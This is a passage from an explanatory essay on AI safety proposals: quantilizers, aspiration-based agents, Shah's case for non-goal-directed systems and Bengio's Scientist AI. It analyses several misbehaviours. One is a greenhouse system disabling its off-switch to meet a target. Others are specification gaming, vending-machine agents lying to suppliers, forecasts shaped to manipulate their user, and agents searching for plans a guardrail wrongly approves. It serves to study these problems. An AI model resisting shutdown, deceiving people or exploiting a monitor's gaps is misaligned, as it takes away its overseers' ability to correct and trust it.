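where D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. The expected cost can therefore be at most 10 times that of the base distribution for the top 10%, and 100 times for the top 1%. Drawing ten plans from the gardener's distribution and taking the best has the same limit of 10, because the ruinous plan can win only if it is among the ten.

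Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examines when this protection holds. He splits the true value of an action into the stated score U and everything the designer left out, I. If the omitted part can only make things worse, and costs k on average in the human demonstrations, then

true value ≥ (quantilizer's average U) − k/q

The bound fails if the omitted part can also bring large benefits. Some of the gardener's plans might then have terrible hidden losses while others have equally large hidden gains. These would cancel out on average, but a quantilizer could still pick the plans with the losses.

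Carey also trained quantilizers on three simulated tasks by having them imitate the human demonstrations with the highest stated scores.

| Task | Stated score | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitating all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | distance to the right | stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | somewhat worse |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | forward lean | leaned forward and fell over | much better with the top 1% |
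| Play video pinball without a known trick | game score | used the trick, trapping the ball between two bumpers | somewhat worse |

The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks, which supports the case against maximising a flawed score. The case for quantilizing over simple imitation is much weaker, because imitation did better than quantilizing on two of the three tasks, including pinball, the only one with a theoretical guarantee.

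Long tasks are another problem. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes three decisions separately, a harmful sequence of three actions can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Applying the method once to whole plans avoids this, but the number of possible plans grows too fast for this to be practical on large problems. According to a comment in a newsletter discussion at Forethought, a research organisation, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Carey's method works when people can demonstrate the task, but for tasks nobody can do, there are no demonstrations to select from.

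### Would a system with a target still seek control?

A system whose goal is to make only a trillion paperclips may still come into conflict with people, because they might switch it off before it has finished. Critics of the aspiration project raise this objection, and one of them considers quantilizers a dead end for the same reason.

Whether the objection applies depends on how demanding the target is. Suppose the greenhouse system has to produce 6 kg of tomatoes on average, and there is a 10% chance that the owner will switch it off and get no harvest. If the system can grow up to 10 kg when left on, it can aim for 6.67 kg in those cases and average 0.9 × 6.67 = 6 kg without touching the switch. But if it can grow only 6.5 kg, leaving the switch alone gives an average of at most 5.85 kg. The system will then disable the switch if it can, because it can't reach the target any other way.

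Even in the first case, the target gives the system no reason to leave the switch alone. Disabling it and growing exactly 6 kg would also produce the right average, so the choice depends on the system's other criteria. A preference for normal behaviour would favour leaving the switch alone, but a preference for reliable results would favour disabling it, because the variance of the harvest is 4 with a working switch and 0 without one. A system told to maximise its chance of hitting the target is even worse, because it is again a maximiser and gains from every increase in certainty.

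Alex Turner argues more generally that satisficers and quantilizers tend to seek power too. Roughly, a system that stays switched on can reach many more outcomes than one that has shut down, so for most goals, the suitable plans involve staying on. The designers of aspiration-based agents answer that such arguments seem to assume a random choice among suitable plans, whereas their agents would choose by explicit safety criteria. They are working on criteria that measure an agent's power and resources at each step.

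This is a fair answer to Turner, but it means the safety comes more from the criteria than from the target. The designers largely accept this, and describe aspirations as possibly necessary for safety but not sufficient. They also think conflicts over a trillion paperclips are really conflicts between people, so a system should refuse tasks that would interfere with what others want. For the most powerful systems, a human jury might have to approve each plan.

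### Targets stated in words

A language model told to "keep the air at 21 degrees" has no program that recalculates its target at every step, as an aspiration-based agent does. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models keep to limits anyway. People often assume language models are safer than reward-trained maximisers because they predict text and don't persistently optimise anything. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, say they wanted to know whether the old worry about a machine that makes endless paperclips still applied.

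The researchers gave the models simple, many-step tasks based on basic principles of biology and economics. Some involved homeostasis, in which a quantity such as body temperature has a target value and too much of it is harmful. Others required the model to use resources sustainably or balance several objectives. The researchers kept the observations simple so that a failure was unlikely to come from misreading a complicated scene.

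The models understood the tasks and at first did them well. Later they began to act like runaway maximisers, pursuing a single objective without limit, particularly when they had several to balance. They continued even when their scores turned negative. The scores didn't change the models' parameters, so the drift happened within a run, not through training.

The researchers suspect that language models are still biased towards a single, unbounded objective, even though they look balanced. The behaviour alone doesn't establish this, because a model also reads the growing record of its own actions and may be continuing a pattern it has started, much as the vending-machine model kept writing about an emergency that didn't exist. One could test this second explanation by deleting the record halfway through a run while keeping the instruction and the current readings. If the model went back to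 its target, the record would be the more likely cause.

On either explanation, a limit stated in words is unreliable over a long task. If a quantity has a known safe range, it would be better to have an ordinary program enforce that range, as a thermostat does, and let the language model decide what to do within it.

### Systems without a goal of their own

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, questions whether a highly intelligent system needs a goal. The usual argument that it does is based on coherent preferences. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to chocolate and chocolate to apples might pay a little for each exchange and end up where they started, with less money. On this argument, an intelligent agent would avoid such losses, so it must maximise some expected utility. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Shah replies that the argument applies only to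 agents that already have preferences. A program, however intelligent, can choose actions without searching through them and rating their consequences.

One can still describe such a program as maximising something. A reader of Shah's essay points out that the same can be said of a rock, which perfectly achieves the goal of obeying the laws of physics. That description is correct, but it doesn't help predict whether the rock will resist being moved.

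Shah suggests several alternatives to a system that optimises one goal over the long term. People could give a system instructions in ordinary language, which it would interpret with common sense, so it wouldn't stop anyone from changing an instruction. Many limited services could also work together. For example, one might spend an hour writing a plan, and another might carry out the next hour's work and leave notes for its successor. Shah doesn't claim to know how to build such systems, and he expects powerful AI to be goal-directed by default because goal-directed systems are economically efficient.

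The vending-machine agents were a rough version of Shah's first alternative, since people gave them a goal in plain language and left the rest to the models' judgement. Several of them lied to suppliers. The common sense he has in mind includes knowing what people would object to and acting on that knowledge.

### Asking for probabilities instead of actions

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would only answer questions. One part, a world model, would generate theories to explain what it has observed, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. People would then decide what to do.

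Unlike a chatbot, Scientist AI would learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it. If a manufacturer labels a pesticide harmless to bees, one explanation is that the claim is true, and another is that the manufacturer wants to sell the product. The system should weigh both explanations by the evidence.

Suppose some seedlings are wilting, and the system assigns probability 0.7 to overwatering as the cause and 0.3 to a fungus. If the owner watered them tonight, they would die with probability 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.4 under the second. The answer to "Will they die if I water them?" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The owner learns that watering is risky, but the calculation doesn't favour living seedlings over dead ones.

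### When answers turn into actions

This changes if a program generates the questions and acts on the answers. It could request the probability that each of a thousand actions will bring the greenhouse to 21 degrees, carry out the one most likely to succeed, and repeat. The combination is a planner with an explicit objective, even though the part that answers has no goal. According to a comment on Shah's essay, goal-directed behaviour also results from asking a system that reasons by logic which action would maximise a function, and then taking that action. If the greenhouse program's questions are about the thermometer reading instead of the air temperature, it will choose the lamp beside the sensor.

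People can also act on the system's answers. Suppose the system predicts an 80% chance of frost damage, so the owner covers her plants and no damage occurs. If training scores the system on what happened after she read the forecast, it could learn to make forecasts that come true because of how she responds to them. For example, predicting that her plants will die might lead her to give up on them.

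Another reader of Shah's essay suggests an oracle that never considers the effects of its own answers. It would search its world model for a fixed number of steps, then give its best guess. It couldn't set out to deceive anyone, since deception requires predicting how a listener will react. The reader regards building such an oracle as an open problem. Its forecasts would also be wrong whenever people acted on them, unless they asked a conditional question such as "How much damage will there be if I leave the plants uncovered?"

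Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was below a limit. The limit has to account for how many actions the agent takes. If each of 500 actions has an independent 0.5% chance of causing harm, all of them pass a limit of 1%, but the chance that at least one causes harm is about 92%.

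The agent may also search for harmful plans that the guardrail wrongly approves, just as a planner can exploit errors in its world model. Somebody also has to define "harm", which brings back the specification problem.

Having people decide whether to act on a system's answers prevents some of this, but it is slow and relies on their judgement. In the discussion of Shah's essay, one critic argued that competition could push developers back towards goal-directed agents, which provide efficiency "for free", and that systems which depend on people inherit human weaknesses, including vulnerability to manipulation. Shah took the efficiency point seriously, but replied that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and he hoped developers could be convinced of the danger. He also thought a goal-directed agent wouldn't escape human weaknesses, since its goal has to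 come from people too.
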